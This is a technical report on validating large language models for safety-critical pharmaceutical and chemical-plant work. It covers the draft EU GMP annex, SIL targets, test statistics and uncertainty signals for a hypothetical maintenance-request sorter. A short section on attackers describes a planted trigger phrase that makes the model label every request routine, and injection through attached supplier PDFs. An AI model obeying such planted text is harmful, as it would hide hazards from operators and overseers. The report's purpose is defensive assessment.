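Testing by site would have exposed the fault before anyone relied on the tool. An uncertainty signal would have exposed it only if it had risen on the packaging reports, and a model that treats the absence of the word "sterile" as a sign of low risk could well be confident about them. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at a site not represented in its training data.

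Subgroups increase the amount of test data needed, because each must have enough examples for a reliable result. For example, a model that misses nearly 6 percent of urgent requests from the packaging hall would still label all 50 in a test correctly about one time in twenty. Experts must approve the metrics and pass marks before testing starts, and may set different pass marks for different subgroups. These requirements are no harder to meet with an LLM than with another model.

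Test data must be independent, meaning that nobody used it to develop the model. A customer cannot inspect the vast body of text an LLM was trained on, so it cannot prove that published documents, or old records that may have leaked, are independent. Drapeau considers independence impossible to prove for an LLM at all, but the draft allows a manufacturer to collect test data after training has finished. If the vaccine factory downloads a model in January and tests it on requests that technicians write from February onwards, those requests cannot have been in the training text. The factory still has to keep them away from the staff who adjust the LLM's instructions, because rewriting a prompt after seeing the test cases fits the system to the test.

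The annex also requires a record of the features that contributed to each decision during testing, and a review of whether they were relevant. For a maintenance request, the features are its words. Drapeau warns that an LLM asked to explain its answer only generates more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer. This warning doesn't apply to LIME, one of the techniques that the draft suggests, which makes many small changes to an input and observes how the output changes. LIME could show that "warm" moved a request towards "urgent". It would be much less help with a five-page investigation report, because there is no single decision to explain.

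Finally, the manufacturer must record any change to the model or the system around it and assess whether to repeat the tests. A supplier that hosts an LLM may replace the model, or alter its hidden instructions or safety filters, without the customer noticing. Drapeau describes change control as only "a hope" when the customer cannot see the changes. Using a downloaded model avoids this problem. For a hosted model, a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes would help.

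### The confidence clauses

Two clauses concern confidence. When a manufacturer tests a model that predicts or classifies, the system should, "where applicable", log the model's confidence score for each result. The model should also have a suitable threshold so that it makes predictions only when appropriate. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider whether the model should mark the result "undecided".

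These requirements are weak. The PIC/S wording only obliges the manufacturer to consider an undecided flag, although Drapeau describes the requirements as thresholds that force one. The logging clause applies to testing, not to daily use. The text does not define a confidence score, require it to be calibrated, give a number for "very low" or specify who deals with an undecided case. A model that reported 99 percent confidence in every result could therefore pass, because its log would be complete and no result would fall below its threshold.

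Whether an LLM can provide a useful score is disputed. Drapeau argues that a token's probability measures how likely the text is, not whether it is true, so an LLM can be fluently and confidently wrong. The undecided flag, however, depends on scores being lower when the LLM's label is likely to be wrong. The objection is serious for free text, where a true statement can have many wordings that split the probability between them. If the LLM only chooses between "urgent" and "routine", the probability of each word at least refers to the decision itself. A manufacturer can then measure whether wrong labels have lower scores than right ones.

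The logging clause would supply the data for such a measurement. The annex also requires very reliable labels for the test cases, so the manufacturer would have a score and a verified answer for each one. To check calibration, ISPE suggests the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong label given with 90 percent confidence has a squared difference of 0.81, and a right one has 0.01. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so a manufacturer that wants to use the undecided flag should separately check how well the signal separates wrong answers from right ones.

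An undecided outcome also complicates another clause, which requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau observes that most companies have never measured how often their staff get such decisions wrong. IFPMA likewise accepts that a fair standard for AI requires measuring human performance. Even a company that has measured its staff's error rate can make the wrong comparison with the model.

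A fair test of an LLM that passes difficult cases to a person compares the whole new process, including the person, with the whole old one. Suppose a planner at the vaccine factory sorts 500 urgent requests a year and wrongly marks 15 of them routine, a miss rate of 3 percent. The planner misses 8 of the 100 that are badly written and 7 of the other 400. An LLM now labels the 400 itself, marks the badly written 100 undecided and sends them to the planner. The LLM misses 8 of its 400 and the planner still misses 8 of the 100, so the factory now misses 16 urgent requests instead of 15. The LLM's miss rate of 2 percent is lower than the planner's original 3 percent only because the LLM had the easier requests.

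The draft lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then define that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency, and keep records. In some cases this means reviewing every output. Bhandari thinks the human part is harder, since most teams have more practice at testing software than at showing that people review consistently. ISPE wants automated monitoring that sends outputs to an expert only when they cross a preset threshold. That would save a lot of work, but safety would depend on the signal, because nobody would review an error made with high confidence.

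### The case for the ban and the objections

Alstrup's case for excluding LLMs rests on weaknesses in both the models and the people who review their output. As McGhee reports, LLMs hallucinate and tend to give an answer when they should express uncertainty. Human reviewers may not catch these errors. Alstrup cited research showing that people become less vigilant when they review AI output, particularly if it is usually right, so improving the LLM could make the remaining errors harder to catch. Excluding LLMs avoids relying on either the model or the reviewer to catch a mistake that could reach a patient.

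The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried shows that LLMs' tendency to answer even when unsure can be changed. But fewer errors on factual questions don't establish that an LLM is safe to use in releasing a batch of vaccine, and anyone who wants to use one this way should have to provide evidence that it is.

Most of the industry's objections concern the form of the rule. According to Paris's report on an April conference (*European GMP Regulations*, 2026), a major theme of the consultation was that the guidance should not prohibit any specific technology outright. ISPE wants manufacturers to be able to use LLMs in critical applications if they evaluate the models rigorously and justify the risk. If both uses count as critical, a ban on a type of model applies equally to a tool that suggests a category for a label-printing fault and one that decides whether a batch is sterile.

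Another objection is that medicines manufacturing already copes with variable results. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch points out that manufacturers already use statistics to validate processes such as visual inspection, and says that similar principles could apply to probabilistic AI. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, asks whether regulators are applying the same standard to AI as to people. Human inspection is accepted even though an inspector who examines the same vial twice may well reach different conclusions.

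The comparison is a good argument against the determinism clause, but a weaker one for admitting LLMs. Drapeau accepts that industry can control variation, and sees the real difficulty in the combination of varying outputs, training data that nobody can inspect, unreliable confidence and changes that the supplier controls. Errors also spread differently, because two tired inspectors will usually miss different vials, while an LLM that misreads packaging reports will misread them on every shift and at every site that uses it. Statistical validation can allow for this only if the test includes the kind of case that the model gets wrong.

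IFPMA calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive but concedes one of Alstrup's points, saying that automation bias may be more common with LLMs because some of their outputs seem human. It wants reviewers to have proper training and clear responsibility. A recent US case suggests that the concern is practical. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter criticising a manufacturer for using AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. An uncertainty signal would not have fixed this problem, because it can help a manufacturer choose which documents to review but cannot make the review adequate.

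The FDA has not proposed a similar ban. Its draft guidance of January 2025 sets out seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible for a particular use, which is close to what the European industry wants. Under this guidance, a manufacturer could present an uncertainty signal as part of its evidence, but would have to prove that the signal works for that use.

### The 2026 workshop and the revision

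By December 2025, according to McGhee, the drafters were debating whether to keep the ban, allow LLMs in critical applications under human oversight, or allow them with technical guardrails. Industry associations repeated their request for a more flexible approach at a meeting in February, but the regulators took no position on it, according to the meeting notes (EMA, 2026). Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters' main task was to decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing between deterministic and probabilistic models, and instead consider a model's effect on patients and products and how to reduce the risks.

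EMA then held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's page on the event, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions it put to the experts, several of which bear directly on uncertainty signals. EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain hallucinations, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It asked what must happen when guardrails "fail or detect uncertainty", so that somebody can step in before a product is affected. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

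That last question is the most important for anyone who hopes a confidence score will allow language models into critical uses. If the answer is yes, the annex may still reserve some decisions for people or simpler models, however good the signal. If the answer is no, a manufacturer will need test results for its own task, since a signal that ranks errors well on maintenance requests may rank them poorly on deviation reports.

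EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry associations, so the evidence came largely from one side. These speakers know the factories and the available tools, but their associations had already asked EMA to relax the ban. EMA said it expected a report with the experts' input.

In February 2026, after about 1,300 public comments, EMA expected to publish the final text of the annex by the end of the year. By June the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on its data and AI work. Pharmaceutical Online noted that the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November. The exclusion of LLMs is therefore not yet in force, but a manufacturer that builds one into a critical process now may have to remove it within months. In the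 meantime, manufacturers can run an LLM alongside their staff without acting on its outputs, and log a confidence score and a verified answer for each case.

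## Assessing the risk and setting a target error rate

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set a pass mark before testing, and the draft medicines annex has a similar requirement for drug makers, but neither gives a number, so each company has to derive its own. Safety engineers already have a method for doing this for valves and shutdown systems, and most of it also applies to LLMs. They define what the system will do, list the ways a wrong output could hurt someone, grade how bad each outcome would be, identify what else would stop the harm, and only then work out how often the system can be allowed to be wrong. The order matters because a company that starts with the accuracy its LLM achieves will be tempted to decide that this accuracy is enough.

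### From the LLM's role to a tolerable error rate

At the chemical plant, the LLM only labels requests. It cannot close a request, postpone one or write to any other system. If somebody later lets it merge duplicate requests, the risk assessment has to start again, because a wrongly merged request disappears instead of waiting in a queue.

The sorter can cause harm in obvious ways, by labelling an urgent request routine, labelling a routine one urgent, or returning nothing because a server is down. It is easier to overlook the harm from mislabelling a request about the safety equipment itself, such as "gas detector in bay 3 stuck at zero". If the LLM labels that one routine, the plant goes a week without a protection it relies on when solvent leaks. Ordinary software can recognise these requests by their equipment numbers, so the plant sends them all straight to a planner without using the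 LLM.

The assessor then grades the worst credible outcome of each error, assuming that no other protection stops it. For the sorter, a false urgent label could at worst waste an hour, while a missed solvent leak could cause a severe or fatal burn. Other protections are assessed only in the next step, so that they are not counted twice, and they count only if they work independently of the LLM. For example, a planner who reads only the urgent queue would not catch a request that the LLM wrongly put in the routine queue.

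Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives a simple formula for the last step, for safety functions that rarely have to act. The tolerable probability of failure is h / d, where h is how often the company can tolerate the hazardous event and d is how often the safety function has to prevent it. For example, if pressure would burst a vessel once in ten years without a relief valve, and the company tolerates one burst in 10,000 years, the valve may fail once in every 1,000 times it has to open.

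The same division works for the sorter, shown here with invented figures. Suppose 50 of the plant's 500 urgent requests a year report a fault that could injure someone if it waited a week. Operators on their daily rounds notice nine in ten of these faults before they get worse, which leaves five a year. Gas detectors and automatic shutdowns prevent an injury in 99 out of 100 of the remaining cases, which leaves 0.05 injuries a year. If the LLM labelled every urgent request routine, the plant could therefore expect one injury every 20 years. If the plant tolerates one injury from this cause every 1,000 years, the LLM may miss 0.001 / 0.05, or 2 percent, of urgent requests.

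That 2 percent figure is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If the operators notice eight faults in ten instead of nine, the tolerable miss rate halves to 1 percent.

### AI inside, beside and behind a safety function

How much of this burden falls on the LLM depends on its role in relation to the plant's safety functions. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) offers guidance, but sets no requirements, for three uses: AI inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by a non-AI safety function, and AI used to design and develop safety functions.

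An LLM that decided whether a pressure reading should open the relief valve would be part of the safety function. Every dangerous mistake it made would be a failure of that function, so it would have to meet the function's full target.

The LLM has to meet the fewest requirements in the guarded arrangement. Suppose an LLM adjusts a reactor's cooling water, and a separate hard-wired trip stops the reactor at a fixed temperature. Engineers can build and test the trip by established methods, and the claim that the reactor is safe depends on the trip. The company doesn't have to show that the LLM is usually right, but it does have to show that the LLM cannot disable the trip and does not trigger it too often.

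How often the trip fails depends partly on how often it has to act. Suppose it fails once in every hundred times. If ordinary faults overheat the reactor once in ten years, the trip will fail to stop the overheating about once in 1,000 years. If bad settings from the LLM overheat the reactor four times a year, the same trip will fail about once in 25 years. The trip makes unstopped overheating a hundred times less frequent, but the frequency still depends on the LLM's error rate.

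TR 5469 also grades how closely an AI system is tied to a safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises the grades. They run from A1, for AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, for AI that has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it because designers have segregated it and limited its behaviour. A second scale classifies the technology by whether developers can build and review it with existing safety methods. They can do so entirely for Class I, only partly for Class II, and not at all for Class III. An LLM appears to be Class III. That does not rule out using one at level D, because the existing risk-reduction measures still apply to the rest of the system. The sorter is close to level D, as long as requests about detectors and trips never reach it.

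When an LLM helps to build a safety function, for example by drafting the program for a shutdown controller, its mistake can go unnoticed for years after anyone last used the LLM. Checking the draft as strictly as a person's work guards against this. Railway engineers are working on rules for this kind of use. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the European rail software standard that would give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical and clarify the provisions on AI in support tools.

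Safety engineers reduce risk in much the same order as Article 9 of the AI Act: safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses only the guards and protective devices. It therefore provides no method for an LLM that writes warnings or operating instructions, which are part of the information for users.

### A risk matrix for LLMs in engineering work

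In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) at the FZI Research Center in Karlsruhe present the LLM Risk Assessment Framework, a method that covers such office-based uses.

A company first grades the LLM's autonomy. At level 0 (assisted), the LLM only improves what the user gives it. At level 1 (guided), it proposes ideas of its own, and a person approves each one before it takes effect. At level 2 (supervised), it carries out defined tasks while people watch and step in if necessary. At level 3 (fully automated), its output takes effect without anyone checking it.

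The company then grades the impact of a wrong output. Impact is low if the consequences are minimal or reversible. It is medium if a mistake can spread into later engineering steps and affect cost, performance, safety or quality. It is high if the LLM directly influences the system's design or behaviour, or uses sensitive data, and an error could have severe consequences.

A matrix combines the two grades into one of four risk levels, each with its own controls. Minimal-risk uses need only normal quality management and a person to check that outputs are plausible. For low-risk uses, Otten and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and some explanation of the outputs. Medium-risk uses need explicit validation before deployment and a person to confirm the results. High-risk uses need comprehensive validation, a fallback, robust explanations, technical safeguards against uncontrolled actions,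 and an assurance process like the one that produces a safety case.

In one worked example, a tool that checks engineering requirements and suggests better wording is low-risk because it is guided and has medium impact. In another, a tool that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them is high-risk. It counts as fully automated because its users cannot judge its answers, and its impact is high. Otten and colleagues suggest that a legal expert may have to verify the answers.

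The legal example is a warning for industry because a person who reads an output but cannot judge it does not lower the autonomy level. The maintenance sorter is also fully automated, because a label moves a request before anyone reads it. Since a request could report a solvent leak, the impact and the risk are both high. If a planner confirmed every label, the autonomy level would drop to guided, but the planner would again have to read all 27 requests a day.

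Otten and colleagues relate their grades to the severity, controllability and exposure that safety engineers use. Impact corresponds to severity and autonomy to controllability. The matrix has no axis for exposure, which is how often people use the LLM, so a sorter that handles one request a week gets the same result as one that handles 10,000 a year. The plant's gas detectors don't affect the result either. The framework also doesn't measure how mature an LLM application is, which the researchers leave to future work. The framework suits a company that has to screen many proposed uses quickly, but the company still needs the h / d calculation for those that come out as high-risk.

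### What IEC 61508 demands

If an LLM is part of a safety function, IEC 61508, the general standard for such functions, applies in full. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that a hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box, so an AI system gets its safety integrity level (SIL) in the same way as a set of relays. They think an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it. This is a strict condition, because an operator alone at night during an alarm may have the authority to override the LLM but no reason to.

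The numerical target depends on how often the function has to act. If it acts no more than once a year (low demand), the target is a probability of failing when needed, which must be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 at SIL 1. If it acts more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures, which must be between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1. Each higher level is ten times stricter, as a chart from the instrument maker PR electronics shows. Other industries have their own scales, and aviation's strictest level corresponds to roughly 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020).

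People often compare these rates with an AI model's accuracy, which is misleading unless they convert it to errors per hour. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the train maker Alstom, note that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 percent accuracy and that this falls short of any SIL. For example, a model that is 99 percent accurate and makes one decision a minute makes 0.6 errors an hour. Even if only one error in a thousand is dangerous, that is 60 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. The hourly rate would be far lower if the model made only one decision a year.

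The number is only part of a SIL, because the level also affects how rigorously engineers must develop the system, as Omron explains. The automation company ABB calls the necessary evidence "far more than a quantitative exercise". The contents list of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next version of the standard's software part, includes the steps for software. Developers specify the safety requirements, plan the validation, design the architecture, write the code, and test each module and then the modules together. They also control every later modification, and the result undergoes a functional safety assessment.

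An LLM doesn't fit this sequence, because nobody wrote the rule by which it decides that a request is routine, so there is no line of code to trace back to a requirement. Engineers normally check code coverage, the share of a program that their tests have exercised, but an LLM runs essentially the same code for every request, so full coverage would show almost nothing. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the standard's tables, which specify the techniques to use at each SIL, are insufficient for AI because developers avoid and remove its faults by different means. The paper considers adding tables for each kind of AI, whose techniques would have to be as effective as the traditional ones at the same SIL.

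IEC 61508 mentions AI, though in a sense that predates LLMs. A table in the software part marks "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 to SIL 4. *AI at work* (2021) reports that it is neither recommended nor discouraged at SIL 1. Another part of the standard describes AI as a very efficient aid to forecasting and correcting faults. Both passages concern software that repairs or reconfigures a control system after something has gone wrong. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the table's warning doesn't cover AI that performs the control function itself. This reading is reasonable but doesn't help a developer much, because the standard's development steps still apply.

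Braband and Schäbe propose an alternative to the development steps. They would treat an AI model's mistakes as random failures, like a relay that sticks, and give the model part of the failure rate that the SIL allows. But most LLM errors are not random in this sense. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design or its surroundings can remove, and an LLM's repeated misreading of a particular phrase fits that definition. A statistical treatment can still work, but only if test cases occur in the same proportions as real ones. Braband and Schäbe accept this condition and would also have an assessor analyse the model itself.

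All of this describes the standard's second edition, published in 2010 and still current. Voting on the third edition's software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition will contain guidance on "data driven systems", a term that doesn't necessarily mean machine learning. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) says it will also make some provision for non-deterministic algorithms, but gives no details. Anton Alexeev, the safety engineer who wrote the article, seems to think the subject is far from ready.

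ISO/IEC are preparing more specific rules in a technical specification, TS 22440, with the same title as TR 5469. Its first part will set requirements for the same three uses of AI, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* states that developers are to apply it together with existing functional safety standards. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, according to the British standards body BSI. Comments on the draft of its third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and the series was still in development in the autumn. No company can yet claim to comply with it. Carmakers have a published document of their own, ISO/PAS 8800.

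### How many tests a target needs

Suppose an LLM's true error rate is p, and a company tests it on n independent cases. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a perfect result becomes. The company can therefore ask for the highest p at which a perfect result would still happen one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

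If a model makes no errors in n tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To support a claim that the error rate is at most 1 percent, the company needs 299 error-free tests. If any test produces an error, this formula no longer applies, and the company needs a different bound and more tests.

The same reasoning applies to failure rates per hour. To show fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, a system has to run for about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a dangerous failure. The table gives the evidence needed for the least strict end of each SIL.

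| Level | Probability of failing when needed (low demand) | Error-free tests | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand) | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

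Braband and Schäbe give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, which is the strict end of the band, and note that this much operating time is hard to accumulate in practice. Running many copies at once helps, since 34 plants collect 34 years of operation in one year, but only if the copies are alike and work in similar conditions. A supplier that replaces the model every few months would have to restart the count each time.

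The low-demand figures are much easier to reach. A company could run 29 tests in a morning and 299 in a week, so an LLM could easily meet the numerical target for low-demand SIL 1. It would still not comply with the standard, because test results don't replace the required specification, traceable design and assessment of how the developers worked.

Tests show how a system behaves on cases like those tested. A low-demand safety function is for situations that almost never happen, so testers have to invent them and may leave out the one that matters. Evidence about the design is meant to show why the function should also work in untested situations.

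The formula also assumes that the test cases are independent and match the mix of inputs the system meets in service, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls the operational profile. The cases are independent if the LLM handles each one in a fresh session, but not if an AI agent carries memory from one task to the next, because an early mistake can then cause later ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that such agents need a fundamentally different model.

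One measure of reliability counts future tasks instead of time. A plant that accepts a 1 percent miss rate on 500 urgent requests a year should expect about five misses, and its chance of missing none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

### Attackers need a separate assessment

These calculations assume that people write requests because they want something repaired. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, distinguishes safety from security by whether there is an adversary.

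An attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from the operational profile. Suppose an odd phrase makes the LLM label any request routine, and that the phrase occurs by chance in one request in a million. It will almost certainly never appear in testing, and it adds practically nothing to the error rate. But an attacker who discovers it can add it to every request and succeed every time. Passing 299 tests without error, or even 299,000, would therefore put no limit on how often that attack works.

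For some image-recognition models, engineers can prove that the result will stay the same as long as any change to the picture is below a certain size. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider such proofs a relevant way to assess models for safety-critical use. They are harder to apply to maintenance requests, because a small change to the text can greatly change its meaning, as when one letter turns "leak now isolated" into "leak not isolated".

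A SIL doesn't fill this gap. According to the IEC, IEC 61508 requires developers to consider malicious action in the hazard and risk analysis, but sets no further requirements for it and refers developers to the separate IEC 62443 family of security standards.

The assessor should start by asking who can write text that the model reads. At the chemical plant, this includes operators, contractors with a login and, if the LLM also reads attachments, any supplier whose PDF someone attaches to a request. An employee who wants to hide a leak can simply not report it, so the more serious threat is an outsider whose text ends up in an honest employee's request. The plant can remove most of that threat by letting the LLM read only the request form. It has also limited the damage an attacker can do, because the LLM can return only two labels and cannot open a valve. An uncertainty signal adds little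 protection against such attacks.

Among the solutions Ludvigsen lists are additional systems around the LLM and, in certain situations, not using one at all.

### A measured error rate on maintenance decisions

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 29 LLMs on a task close to the sorter's. The questions describe a piece of equipment and the sensor conditions that triggered an alert, such as a temperature above a limit for two hours. In most questions, the LLM has to choose the most relevant inspection or repair from four options. The team generated 6,690 questions from 118 rules that engineers had written for 16 types of equipment, mostly air-handling units, chillers and boilers in large buildings.

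The best model scored 73.6 percent, so it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Nine engineering practitioners who answered a sample of the questions averaged 45 percent. Matching human performance would therefore be an undemanding target on this task.

Results on variations of the test were more worrying. The best model's score fell by 13.8 points when questions had ten options instead of four. De Silva and colleagues also reversed the conditions in some questions so that the original answer became wrong, and the best model still chose that answer 63 percent of the time. They conclude that LLMs recognise the rules as familiar templates instead of working out whether the conditions hold. The sorter could similarly confuse "the leak has stopped" with "the leak has not stopped", so its test should include pairs of requests that differ only by a negation.

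Removing the equipment descriptions from the questions lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 10.2 percent in the three models tested. The plant should therefore give the LLM the relevant entry from its equipment register with each request, which is easy to do and may improve accuracy.

Many of the benchmark's 6,690 questions come from the same rules, so De Silva and colleagues calculate that together they carry about as much information as 130 independent questions. A perfect score on 6,690 independent questions would put an upper limit of about 0.04 percent on the error rate, but with 130 the limit is 2.3 percent. A plant that enlarges its test set by rewording the same few leak reports would likewise overestimate how much evidence it has.

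These results don't give the sorter's own error rate. Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among four repairs, but real requests are messier than generated questions. Newer models may also score higher. Still, the results give no reason to assume that an LLM without help will miss fewer than 1 percent of urgent requests.

### The target for the maintenance sorter

The chemical plant's acceptance criterion is that the LLM may label as routine at most 1 percent of the urgent requests it does not defer to a planner. The plant must show with 95 percent confidence that the LLM meets this limit before any label takes effect. The plant counts the planner's own misses separately so that it can compare the whole new process with the old one.

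The h / d calculation gave a maximum miss rate of 2 percent. The plant chooses 1 percent because it has never measured how many faults its operators notice on their rounds, and if they notice only eight in ten, 2 percent would be too lenient. If the original estimates are right, a 1 percent miss rate means about one injury in 2,000 years. The plant should also have planners relabel a sample of old requests to find out what share of urgent ones they used to miss. If they missed fewer than 1 percent, the target has to be stricter.

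The plant can also find out within a reasonable time whether it has met this target. The check needs 299 urgent requests, which take about seven months to arrive at 500 a year, or longer if the LLM defers some of them. During that time the LLM can label requests in the background while planners make the decisions. A target of 0.1 percent would need 2,995 urgent requests, or about six years' worth, and the supplier would have replaced the model long before then. If the calculation had called for 0.1 percent, the right decision would have been to keep a person reading every request, because ease of testing is not a reason to accept a risk.

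False urgent labels need a limit of their own, which can be looser because a single one does little harm.

The 1 percent target also determines how good an uncertainty signal has to be. Suppose the LLM on its own would miss 25 of the 500 urgent requests, or 5 percent, and the plant is willing to defer 50 of them to a planner. The LLM then labels the other 450 and may miss no more than four, so the 50 deferred requests have to include at least 21 of the 25 it would have missed.

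## Choosing an uncertainty signal

To meet its target, the chemical plant needs an uncertainty signal that catches at least 21 of the LLM's 25 misses within 50 deferrals. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty signals. The main families use token probabilities, the confidence the model states in words, the agreement among repeated answers, the spread of meanings among those answers (semantic entropy), or the model's internal activity.

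A deployer may not have enough access to the model to use some of these signals. DNV distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access gives the deployer only the input and output text, grey-box access adds information such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds the model's weights and internal values. A supplier's interface gives black-box or grey-box access. White-box access usually means running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on the company's own computers.

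### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

The uncertainty score is −ln P(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is an answer of T tokens. It is 0 if every token had a probability of 1 and rises as the token probabilities fall.

This score penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer only 0.12, although the model was equally sure of each word. Length normalisation corrects this by dividing the score by the number of tokens:

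U = −(1/T) × ln P(y | x)

Both answers now score 0.105. However, an average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose an LLM writes a 20-token sentence about a bolt's tightening torque, giving 19 of the tokens a probability of 0.99 but the torque figure only 0.3. The normalised score is 0.07, so the sentence appears more certain than one with a probability of 0.9 for every token. Where a single wrong figure could cause harm, the lowest token probability is a safer score.

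Another option is the entropy at each position, −Σ p ln p over all the tokens the model could have written there. It is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that also read images, the highest token entropy in an answer was a better signal than the average, which fits the torque example.

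Probability spread across several possible tokens is harmless when they mean the same thing, as "about" and "approximately" do before a torque figure, but not when the choice is between "85" and "58". Claim-conditioned probability is meant to count only the spread that changes the meaning. At each position, it takes the ten most likely tokens and uses a small language model to identify which agree with the chosen token and which contradict it. It then divides the total probability of the agreeing tokens by the combined probability of both groups, and multiplies these ratios across the answer.

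Token probabilities come from the same run as the answer, so scores based on them add no delay or generation cost. However, some suppliers' interfaces don't provide the probabilities. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) make both points in *UQLM*, which describes their free software toolkit for uncertainty signals.

The maintenance sorter's answer is a single label, so length doesn't matter and the probability of "routine" can be the signal. This works less well if the LLM reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning usually determines the label before the LLM writes it, so the label's probability can be close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that addresses this overconfidence by tracing the tokens in the reasoning that the answer depended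 on most and including their probabilities.

### Confidence in the model's own words

The simplest way to get an uncertainty signal is to ask the LLM to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works through any interface and uses only a few extra tokens.

The confidence scores that models give are often useless for choosing which outputs to defer, because a threshold cannot separate answers with the same score. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation*, 80.7 percent of the readable responses gave the maximum confidence whether or not the answer was right, and the software could not read 9.6 percent of responses. Larger models had the same problems. Letting the model decline to answer worked better, especially with newer and larger models.

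Rewording the prompt can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompt design substantially changed how well the two matched, but according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence. Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately by penalising the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. A plant that rents its LLM usually has to accept the supplier's training.

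P(True) is a related method, introduced by researchers at Anthropic in 2022, in which the model is prompted to label its own answer true or false. The score is −ln p("True"). Computing it requires token probabilities and one extra generation. Without token probabilities, the software can repeat the prompt ten times and count how often the model replies "True". A different LLM can also judge the answer, so that the model doesn't assess its own work, but this means paying for a second model.

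### Agreement among repeated answers

An LLM that lacks a fact tends to make up a different answer each time, as in the birthday example from Kalai and colleagues. Software can use this by sending the same prompt several times, with the temperature high enough for answers to vary, and measuring how much they differ. Agnimo and colleagues used ten answers at temperature 1.

With fixed labels, the measurement is a count. If n is the number of answers and m is the number that give the most common label, the score is

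U = 1 − m/n.

If the sorter returns "routine" eight times out of ten, U is 0.2.

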